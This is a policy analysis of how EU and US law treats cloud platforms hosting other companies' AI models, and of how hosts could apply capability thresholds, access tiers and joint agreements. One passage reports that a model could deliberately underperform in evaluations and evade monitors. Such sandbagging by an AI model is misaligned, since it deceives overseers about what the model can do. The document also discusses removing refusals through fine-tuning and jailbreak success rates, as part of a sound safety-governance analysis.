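Foundry has a web page where customers can chat with its models, although Microsoft could argue that it sells only the bare models. The European Commission explains that a model becomes a system when it gains components such as a user interface, so Microsoft may be the provider of a system on that page. Being one would add few duties, because a general chat page isn't high-risk. Microsoft would mainly have to meet transparency requirements, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

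### Who counts as a model's provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will decide who counts as a model's provider. They don't bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the law, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. The Commission gives the example of a company that uploads its model to a repository run by somebody else, and concludes that the uploader is the provider. It also counts a first release through a cloud service as putting a model on the market. None of its examples covers a platform that runs another company's model and sells the answers. But AWS neither developed Claude nor sells it as an Amazon model, so Anthropic is the provider.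 AWS does far more with Claude than a repository does with a file, since it runs the servers and bills customers, but the definition doesn't depend on who runs the servers.

A developer normally remains the provider even when another company obtains its model outside the EU, builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company that built the product becomes the provider instead. Tencent, a Chinese company, has done this for some of its Hunyuan models, whose licences do not apply in the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 is less clear. It withholds the multimodal models from companies based in the EU but lets people there use products that contain them, so Meta has probably not excluded the EU completely enough to avoid its duties.

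Under the Commission's rule, the provider of an excluded model is the company that integrates it into a system. If AWS offered such a model from its Frankfurt data centres, it could say that it had only hosted the model. The model would then have no provider, although the Commission wrote the rule so that every general-purpose model used in the EU would have one. The Commission would therefore have good reason to treat AWS as the provider, and AWS would be wise to leave such models out of its European regions.

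Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test, which Microsoft later adopted in its framework, is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. In April 2025 Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further, partly so that the model would answer questions DeepSeek's version avoided. The Microsoft name suggests that Microsoft is the provider, but this kind of extra training normally takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission's guidelines deal specifically with modification, so Microsoft would probably not count as a provider under them.

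### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the early signatories. Microsoft and Amazon signed as providers, so their signatures cover their own models, such as MAI and Nova, and don't oblige them to test models that they only host, such as Grok and Claude.

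A provider that does not sign must prove its compliance another way, and the Commission warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. This gives the Commission a reason to examine most closely the developers that have promised the least, including several whose models are on Bedrock and Foundry.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, ask a provider to recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A small developer could be fined a larger share of its turnover, if the Commission could collect the fine.

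The Commission seems in no hurry to use these powers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions prove insufficient. The Commission also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. These include Llama 3.3 and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could still fine-tune on Bedrock in mid-2026.

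All of these powers apply to providers. If the Commission wanted Claude removed from Bedrock in Europe, it would have to ask Anthropic, and Anthropic would have to get AWS to switch off the copy AWS hosts.

### Claude on Bedrock

Suppose the insurer is French and runs its claims tool on a current Claude Fable model. Anthropic is the model's provider. The model very probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, so Anthropic has the extra duties for systemic risk as well as the ordinary ones, such as documentation and a copyright policy. As an American company, it also needs a representative in the EU. The insurer is the provider of its own tool and, when its clerks use it, the deployer. AWS has none of the model provider's duties.

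Supporters of the developer's duty want this result, but Anthropic depends on AWS to fulfil some of that duty. Anthropic must protect the model's "physical infrastructure", which on Bedrock belongs to AWS. It would also have to report a serious incident if thieves copied the weights from an AWS data centre, or if a customer used Claude to cause deaths. AWS would probably discover the theft first, and probably the deaths too, because it holds any text that exists of the customer's exchanges with Claude. The Code asks providers to make it easy for others to report incidents to them, but it can't oblige AWS to report anything about Claude, so Anthropic needs AWS to promise this in their contract.

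AWS would have a duty under the Act if the insurer used Claude to set the price of health insurance. That is a high-risk use, and the Act will require anyone who supplies services or components for such a system to agree in writing with its provider, in this case the insurer, on what information and technical help they will give. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for this kind of high-risk system to December 2027. AWS's duty would be to help the insurer comply, and would not concern whether Claude could help a terrorist.

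### A DeepSeek model on Foundry

Microsoft sells DeepSeek R1 under DeepSeek's name and did not develop it, so DeepSeek is the provider. DeepSeek had published the weights before Microsoft listed the model, and anyone in Europe could download them. Microsoft therefore supplied a model already on the EU market.

DeepSeek's duties under the Act are light. It reported training V3, the model from which it made R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters active for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Because R1 also has a free licence and public weights, DeepSeek doesn't have to give technical documentation to regulators or to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary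 of its training data. The exemption should apply even though Microsoft charges for running the model, because anyone can still get the weights for free.

A newer DeepSeek model trained with more than 10^25 operations would lose the exemption, and DeepSeek would have to run the full set of safety tests. If it didn't, the Commission could fine it or ask it to withdraw the model, but DeepSeek has few assets in Europe and thousands of people would already have copied the model. Microsoft could remove the model from Foundry in a day, but this part of the Act gives the Commission no power to make it do so. Microsoft has no duty under the rules for models, and the Commission has little leverage over DeepSeek, which does. This gap is the best argument European law offers for extending distributors' duties to models.

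### The insurer's fine-tuned copy

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes Llama 3.3 on Bedrock with its 500 letters. Meta says it trained the model, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that makes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The insurer would become the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning exceeded a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. Its job takes about 6.3 × 10^17, some 3 million times less. If Meta had published too little to make an estimate, the Commission would instead use a third of 10^23 as the threshold for a model without systemic risk, and the insurer would still be about 50,000 times below it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, likewise concludes that after modest fine-tuning a company is only the provider of the system it builds.

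It is less obvious who modified the model. The insurer chose the letters, but AWS ran the training and holds the weights. The Commission notes that control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when a model is fine-tuned through an online interface. A developer that runs the fine-tuning service itself could therefore be modifying its own model and remain responsible for the result. On Bedrock, the same reasoning suggests that AWS is the modifier. But the training used too little computation to make the insurer a provider, so it doesn't make AWS one either.

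The law is simple to apply to this job but could be harder to apply to a dangerous one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier becomes a provider "specifically" when it uses more than a third of the original computation. Under the guidelines, that threshold is only an indication, and the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Someone who stripped the refusals from a model with systemic risk could meet that test with a few dollars' worth of training. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, warns that it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply. The computation threshold gives ordinary businesses valuable certainty, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has lost its safeguards.

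### The hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its customers is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly to remove the material once it does. The Act's preamble names cloud computing as an example of such storage. AWS clearly qualifies for this protection when a customer keeps stolen documents in rented storage. It probably also qualifies when a customer imports model weights into Bedrock, at least until it learns that the weights are illegal.

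Liability for a model's answers is a harder question. AWS could argue that it processes each request automatically, takes no interest in the content, and returns an answer that nobody there has seen. It did not train the model or write the prompt. On this view, AWS is at least as neutral as a company that hosts a forum, and making it liable for every sentence would push it to read more of its customers' text.

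The wording favours the argument against the exemption. The exemption covers information that a customer provides, and the insurer's clerk provided only a question. The preamble excludes information that comes from the service provider itself, and cases where the provider plays an active part that gives it knowledge or control. AWS chose the model, runs it and can filter what it produces. When AWS stores nothing, there is no storage to exempt. If a model on Bedrock falsely described a shopkeeper as a convicted thief, a European court would probably not apply the exemption and would decide who was responsible for the statement under ordinary national law.

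In November 2025 a Munich court came close to that question when it ruled on a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society for songwriters. It held that OpenAI, rather than users who typed simple prompts, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. OpenAI had both trained the model and run the service, so the ruling doesn't show whether training or running it would make a company liable if the work were split between Anthropic and AWS.

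The Munich court also found that the lyrics were copied inside the model. If other courts agree, a platform that keeps the weights on European servers might be making copies of its own, whatever customers ask. But a week earlier, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI over an image model, the High Court in London had held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. Both rulings came from first-instance courts.

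The exemption also has limits even for a true host. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, which owns a Romanian classified advertising site, over an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services. The company had removed it within an hour of her complaint. The court held that Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the older version of the hosting exemption to escape data protection law. AWS's position is easier to distinguish from Russmedia's because AWS normally handles customers' text on their instructions, but a platform that set its own purposes for the data would lose that advantage.

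A hosting company must also promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If an AWS reviewer found a plan for a poisoning in stored prompts, AWS would very likely have to report it. The Act also forbids governments to impose on hosts a general duty to monitor everything they store, which limits how far Europe could use Amazon as an enforcer. An EU law that required platforms to scan all prompts would have to make an exception to that rule or treat the platforms as something other than hosts.

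The Digital Services Act also gives very large online platforms special duties to the public. Because X is one of these platforms, the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether it had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its social network. Microsoft does not take on the same duties by selling Grok to businesses on Foundry.

### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". It defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If someone posts a lie about a shopkeeper on a forum, the shopkeeper can usually sue the author but not the forum.

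A developer that runs its own chatbot would struggle to find another content provider to blame. AWS could more plausibly argue that the answer came from Anthropic's model and the customer's prompt, and that AWS supplied only neutral tools. American courts have often protected services whose tools only process what others put in. If a customer asked Claude to write a defamatory letter and then sent it, the customer would be the obvious author.

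On the other hand, Anthropic did not write the sentence about the shopkeeper, and neither did the clerk, if the clerk asked an innocent question. AWS's servers generated it. "In part" is a low bar, and two of the law's drafters, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they did not intend it to protect generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content goes beyond what the law protects. Microsoft would have its strongest defense for Claude in Foundry, where Anthropic runs the model and Microsoft supplies machines and billing. Its defense would be weaker for Grok, which Microsoft operates itself.

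The leading recent cases did not settle this. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. The court applied ordinary defamation law and relied in part on OpenAI's warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes. That month a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the death of a 14-year-old boy. The defendants argued that free speech protected the chatbot's answers, but they did not rely on Section 230 at that stage.

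The Florida case matters to platforms because the judge kept Google in it. The boy's mother claimed Google had helped build the technology and had supplied cloud computing to Character Technologies while knowing of the danger. The judge found it plausible that Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for aiding Character Technologies. Google's ties to the company went much further than ordinary hosting, since the founders had developed the technology at Google. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court examined the ruling.

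For severe misuse, Section 230 may matter less than it seems. A hospital attacked with malware from a hosted model would claim that Microsoft had been careless or had helped the criminals, not that it had published something about the hospital. The Supreme Court made the second claim difficult in 2023, when it held in a case against Twitter that a company is not liable for aiding terrorists merely because it provides an ordinary service to the public and knows that some of them use it. The hospital would have a better case if Microsoft had ignored a warning about the particular customer behind the attack.

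The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. It would treat a company that deploys an AI system as a developer if the company substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Most hosting involves neither. The bill would also require foreign developers to name a US agent to accept lawsuits, which would make it somewhat easier to sue DeepSeek instead of Microsoft.

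### Faulty products

A revised EU Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use through the cloud. People can claim compensation for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't need to prove carelessness.

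The directive gives victims somebody to sue in Europe. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's EU representative are liable too. A distributor becomes liable if the victim cannot find a responsible company in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one within a month of being asked. Suppose a claimant follows advice from the insurer's chat window, mixes two cleaning products and is poisoned. The claimant would sue the insurer first, because it built the tool. If the tool ran on a Chinese model whose developer had no EU representative, and a court treated that model as a separate product, the claimant might also be able to sue the platform that sold access to it.

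Some American states reach a similar result. They normally protect a shop from liability for a faulty product it did not make, but several, including Texas, remove that protection if the manufacturer is bankrupt or outside the courts' reach. Such a law would give a platform that hosts a foreign model a practical reason to find out how safe the model is. American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product, although the judge in Florida accepted that Character Technologies' app could be one for claims about its design.

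Product liability rules deal poorly with deliberate misuse. A model that writes working malware for a criminal has arguably done what the customer wanted, and a victim would have to show that people were entitled to expect stronger safeguards. Product liability also applies only after someone has been hurt. Even so, it currently comes closer than any other area of law to holding a platform responsible for a developer that nobody else can reach.

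### American laws on frontier models

California's *SB 53* defines a frontier developer as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would receive extra scrutiny under EU law but not under SB 53.

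A company that only hosts such a model is not covered. The law defines deploying as making a model available to others for use, which includes what a host does, but it requires the developer to publish the safety report before deployment. A customer who fine-tunes a frontier model is also not covered, because the law applies only to those who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations for training.

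The law places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. It defines an affiliate by control, which a minority stake does not usually give, but Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates may include major investors, which would be important for Amazon and Microsoft. Even if Amazon counted as Anthropic's affiliate, it would not become a developer of Claude. Its revenue would only help to make Anthropic a large developer, which Anthropic already is.

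An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters, including checks on customers who could use the clusters to train a powerful model. SB 53 dropped these duties. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says that the vetoed bill would also have made developers act against other people's misuse of their models, whereas SB 53 imposes no such liability.

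New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, it covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such training. Later amendments brought its definitions close to California's, including the $500 million revenue test. The Act covers models developed or offered in New York, but its duties again fall on the companies that train them, so Microsoft has none under it for GPT or Grok. Illinois's SB 315 applies to Foundry and Bedrock as hosts only if it imposes duties on companies that offer models, not just on those that train them.

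Federal law could still displace the states' rules. Steptoe notes that members of Congress keep proposing bills to override them and that the Trump administration has threatened states whose AI laws it finds burdensome. Overriding the state laws would change little directly for hosted models, since those laws impose no duties on hosts, but it could remove the published safety reports that a careful platform would want to read before listing a model.

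### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Signatories promise to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

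The Trump AI accord does not bind Microsoft or Amazon. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch, but neither signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord doesn't legally bind its signatories either. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties or timetable.

Signing the accord might have changed little for hosted models. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as making every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". That is a developer's duty, so Microsoft could have signed without saying anything about Grok, which it hosts but did not train.

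The accord could help the platforms indirectly. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta have all promised an outside audit, so Microsoft and Amazon could ask to see the auditor's findings before listing a new model from any of them. DeepSeek and Alibaba would have no such report to share. The signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If Congress did so on the accord's own terms, American law would keep placing duties on developers, and hosts could still sell unaudited models.

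## Whether capability thresholds can work for a distributor

Microsoft and Amazon could apply capability thresholds to hosted models without waiting for a law, by extending their existing frameworks. But they wrote those frameworks for models they train, and a distributor can't do everything a developer can. How much a distributor can do depends mainly on who holds the weights and who runs the servers.

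### The parts of a framework

| Part of a framework | Closed model the platform runs (GPT on Bedrock) | Closed model the developer runs (Claude in Foundry) | Open-weight model the platform runs (DeepSeek on either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Thresholds | Alone, with one change | Alone, with one change | Alone, with one change |
| Evaluation with strong elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) | With the developer | With the developer | Alone |
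| Safeguards inside the model | Not at all | Not at all | Alone, by retraining it |
| Safeguards around the model | Alone | With the developer | Alone |
| Security of the weights | Alone | With the developer | Pointless |
| Power to pause | Sales only | Sales only | Sales only |
| Publication | Its own findings | Its own findings | Its own findings |
| Internal sign-off | Alone | Alone | Alone |

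A distributor can keep its list of risk domains, since a nerve agent is equally dangerous whoever trained the model. Its thresholds should compare a new model with what was available before the developer released it. Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond other publicly available tools, and Microsoft considers what a model adds to tools already on the market. If Amazon applied this test to a model that OpenAI was already selling, it could always conclude that listing the model on Bedrock added nothing. Microsoft could reason the same way, and every platform would sell the model without crossing its own threshold.

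The platform depends most on the developer for evaluation. With an ordinary customer's access, Microsoft's testers can connect a closed model to tools, improve their prompts or set several copies to work together. They can't fine-tune it to stop refusing requests unless the developer agrees. As a compromise, they could test the less restricted version that some developers offer to trusted users. According to Amazon (2026), AWS's security teams already use two such models from OpenAI to find and fix software flaws. The same access could help AWS evaluate those models.

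Only the developer can train Claude to refuse more reliably. A platform can retrain an open-weight model, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek R1, though Microsoft did so partly to make the model answer more questions. Classifiers, access limits and monitoring are part of the service, so whoever runs the servers controls them.

If OpenAI finds that a model can write attacks, the finding holds on every platform that runs the same weights, but a finding that its safeguards work applies only to the service OpenAI tested. Amazon's framework already separates the questions of capability and safeguards, citing work by the Frontier Model Forum. A platform could therefore accept a developer's capability results, but it should test the safeguards on its own service.

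A platform that runs a closed model must also protect its copy of the weights. For its most dangerous models, Microsoft expects to limit the bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. If the weights were a terabyte and the connection carried a megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them. The model's answers to customers are mostly short text and need far less bandwidth. But if several platforms host the same model, a thief can choose the one with the weakest security.

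A platform can stop selling a model but can't stop its development. Even stopping sales takes preparation. AWS's Bedrock documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 8 September 2027 as the earliest date on which AWS will retire OpenAI's newest flagship model. Customers will plan around that date, so AWS should tell them in advance what safety problems would lead it to suspend the model sooner.

To adapt internal sign-off to hosted models, a distributor would mostly need to change who signs. Amazon could send a hosted model's results to the executive in charge of Bedrock instead of the head of the team that built the model. That executive would also be responsible for Bedrock's sales, so the chief security officer should be able to block a launch. The platform can publish its own grade, as Microsoft publishes its findings about Grok, but it would need the developer's consent to publish confidential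 test results.

### GPT-6 Astra on Azure and Bedrock

In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September, making Astra its first model at that level. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
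- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests writing attacks on known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent, publicly known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also exploited two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, used them to break out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

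Most customers can't buy that ability, because the ordinary version of Astra refuses advanced hacking work. OpenAI planned to allow such work only for a small group of testers at first, then extend it through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security.

Microsoft began offering Astra to customers in its Limited Access Program on 3 September and expected to reach more of them over the following days. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, also added Astra to paid plans for Copilot, its coding assistant. Amazon made Astra generally available on Bedrock on 8 September, a week after OpenAI confirmed the Critical level. Both platforms charge $10 per million input tokens for their cheapest global service, so a customer that one of them turned away could move to the other and pay the same price for input.

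AWS's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* told customers that Astra was the first model OpenAI had classified as Critical for cybersecurity, and that automated safeguards might pause or stop its work. Microsoft's launch announcement left out the classification. It referred to OpenAI's evaluations, listed Foundry's filters and monitoring, and reminded customers that they must choose suitable controls themselves. Neither company rated Astra on its own scale in these announcements.

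### Astra on the platforms' own scales

OpenAI's Critical level depends on what a model can do without human help. Microsoft's and Amazon's levels depend on how much a model helps a person with a certain amount of skill. A grade on one scale doesn't automatically convert into a grade on another, although a model that needs no guidance should greatly help someone who lacks the skill to guide it.

Astra very probably crosses Amazon's threshold, which covers models that can help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. It also fits Microsoft's high level, which the company illustrates with chains of unknown flaws. Microsoft would probably have to grade it critical, because that level includes meaningfully helping an unskilled person find and exploit major flaws. The main doubt is whether a novice would have "the right tools and access", which OpenAI says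 Astra needs. Microsoft could test this by comparing how well novices find and exploit flaws with and without Astra.

If Microsoft applied its framework to Astra and graded it critical, it would have to give its copy of the weights its strongest protection. Microsoft wrote in February that its security practices for models at this level still needed work. It would also have to add safeguards until Astra's grade fell to medium or below. A model graded medium gives an unskilled person only limited help with simple attacks. Astra refuses 91.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's collection of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft would have to show that its classifiers and account checks stopped enough of the remaining 8.5%.

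Amazon's rule would be easier to satisfy. It requires safeguards that prevent malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability, which seems to allow occasional success. Amazon's senior leaders would review the tests and decide whether to launch the model. Amazon would then publish information about its evaluation, whereas its Bedrock documentation now refers readers to OpenAI's safety pages.

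Both companies might still have sold Astra after all this, but each would have had to test the safeguards on the service its customers use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools, and looks at a wider context for high-risk users. On Bedrock, AWS stores only flagged text from Astra, so it is unclear how well checks that depend on a user's earlier conversations work there.

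### Relying on the developer's framework

Four designs could turn these parts into a policy for distributors. An open-weight model that rival hosts also sell is a hard case for all four. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a model that Microsoft would grade high for cyberattacks, and within a week Foundry, Bedrock and several smaller hosts offer it.

In the simplest design, the developer remains responsible for the thresholds and gives the distributor a signed statement. OpenAI would tell AWS which version of Astra it had tested, what grade that version received and which safeguards AWS must run, and would promise to report any change. This would cost little and avoid duplicate tests. The statement would also give AWS a claim against OpenAI if it had been misled.

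The platform would, however, inherit any gaps in the developer's framework. The weapons category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical risks, while Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks also cover radiological and nuclear ones. The developer can also change its rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework two weeks before using it to classify Astra.

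*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version isn't much of a commitment because it gives no level of assurance for safeguards. A platform could partly fix this by asking for figures, such as how often testers got past the safeguards and how hard they tried.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, at least when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This doesn't show that Astra hid anything in OpenAI's own assessment, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result. But it makes low scores less reassuring, so a platform should also ask how the developer checked for deliberate underperformance.

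The design fails for the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had no published framework to base a statement on, and it has little reason to sign a statement, since hosts can use the weights without its help. Even an honest statement about the model's refusals would mean little once customers could fine-tune them away. Microsoft could refuse to list any highly capable model without an assurance, but that would be a listing condition of its own.

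### Conditions that rise with capability

Bedrock already has something like graduated conditions for access to models. Customers can use Claude Opus 4.8 without AWS storing anything, but must normally accept storage to use Claude Fable. AWS launched Mythos 5 only as a limited preview because its abilities could help both defenders and attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol is generally available, while AWS offers GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, only to eligible customers.

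The developers largely shaped these steps, which are inconsistent across models. AWS retains all Fable traffic under its standard terms but only flagged Astra traffic, even though OpenAI gives Astra its highest grade for hacking. A platform that set its own capability thresholds could apply the same rules to models of similar ability. It might require little of models graded low or medium, locked classifiers and independent test results for those graded high, and monitoring across requests for those graded critical. Anyone who wanted a critical model with weaker refusals would first have to pass a check.

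Microsoft can restrict access to a model it sells by designating it a Limited Access Service and deciding which customers are eligible. But when it launched Astra to a limited group, it said only that access would expand over the coming days, and did not tie the expansion to any test result. A ladder of access works better if customers move up or down it based on evidence rather than elapsed time.

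Microsoft could at least apply this design to the DeepSeek model. It has the weights, so it can remove the refusals, test what the model can do without them, and stop customers from turning off its filter if the result is high. An attacker could then go to a host without these conditions. The platform might also lose honest customers who dislike the checks, so each host would be tempted to wait for the others to act first. Sharing one test among the hosts would reduce the cost of testing, but not the loss of sales.

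### Thresholds for each kind of access

A model is more dangerous when customers can remove its safeguards. Microsoft's framework implies that if a model needs safeguards to lower its rating from high to medium, the company shouldn't offer it in a form that lets customers remove them, because its rating would return to high. Microsoft already makes customers apply before they can change its filters.

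Applied to hosted models, the rule might look like this:

| Kind of access | What the customer can remove | Highest grade, before safeguards, for general sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access, with filters and stored text | Very little | Critical, if the safeguards reduce it to medium |
| No stored text | Monitoring across requests | High, if the other safeguards are enough by themselves |
| Fine-tuning | Refusals | Medium, or high if strong classifiers stay on |
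| Imported weights or rented machines | Nearly everything | Medium |

Under these limits the insurer could use Astra for its claims letters, but Microsoft wouldn't let it fine-tune the model or turn off the filters without a much closer check. Most customers would hardly notice the limits because they want only ordinary access. A platform could therefore adopt this design alone without losing much business, a considerable advantage over a ladder that restricts everybody.

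It also handles the DeepSeek model better. Foundry and Bedrock could sell a filtered version without offering the weights as a ready-made option on rented machines. Customers could still bring the weights themselves. AWS could check whether files imported into Bedrock match the published ones, but even slight fine-tuning would change the files. AWS would then need to compare the weights number by number or test the imported model, both of which mean inspecting a customer's property. On a bare rented server, AWS would usually have no lawful or practical way to inspect the weights.

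So the design mostly stops people who need a ready-made service. That still seems worth doing for a model graded high, since it gets that grade because it helps people with limited skill.

### A joint agreement

The fourth design divides the work between developer and platform by contract. OpenAI and AWS already do some of this for hacking models. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) explains that customers must enrol in OpenAI's access programme and be approved before they can use the models through Bedrock. Amazon says that nobody can read these customers' prompts or the answers. Preventing misuse therefore depends mostly on the approval check, which would not stop a thief who took over an approved security company's account.

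A fuller agreement would give the platform the developer's test results and a less restricted version of the model before launch. It would state who runs each classifier and, when somebody finds a bypass, who must tell whom and how quickly. Either company would have the right to suspend the model. If Amazon and Anthropic had published such terms before June 2026, outsiders could at least have judged whether the companies followed them when Amazon found the flaw in Fable 5.

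The developer can also demand the same terms from every platform. OpenAI, for example, could require Microsoft and AWS to apply equal safeguards to Astra, so that customers could not avoid them by switching platforms. This makes a joint agreement the best of the four designs for closed models, as long as the platform tests the safeguards itself. But the developer and the platform both profit from the sale, so they could agree on weak terms. Publishing the terms and letting an outside evaluator see the test results would make that harder.

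For the DeepSeek model, the agreement would have to be among the hosts, because they don't need DeepSeek's consent to sell it. Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has already drafted a common rating for bypasses. The Forum could also arrange a single test of each open-weight model, with the refusals removed, and share the result with every host. The hosts might break competition law if they also agreed not to sell a competitor's model, so it would be safer for each to apply its own published limits to the shared result.

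Smaller hosts outside the Forum could ignore the result, and some would be in countries beyond the reach of American and European regulators. An attacker who found such a host would have the model with no filter, however carefully Microsoft and Amazon had graded it.
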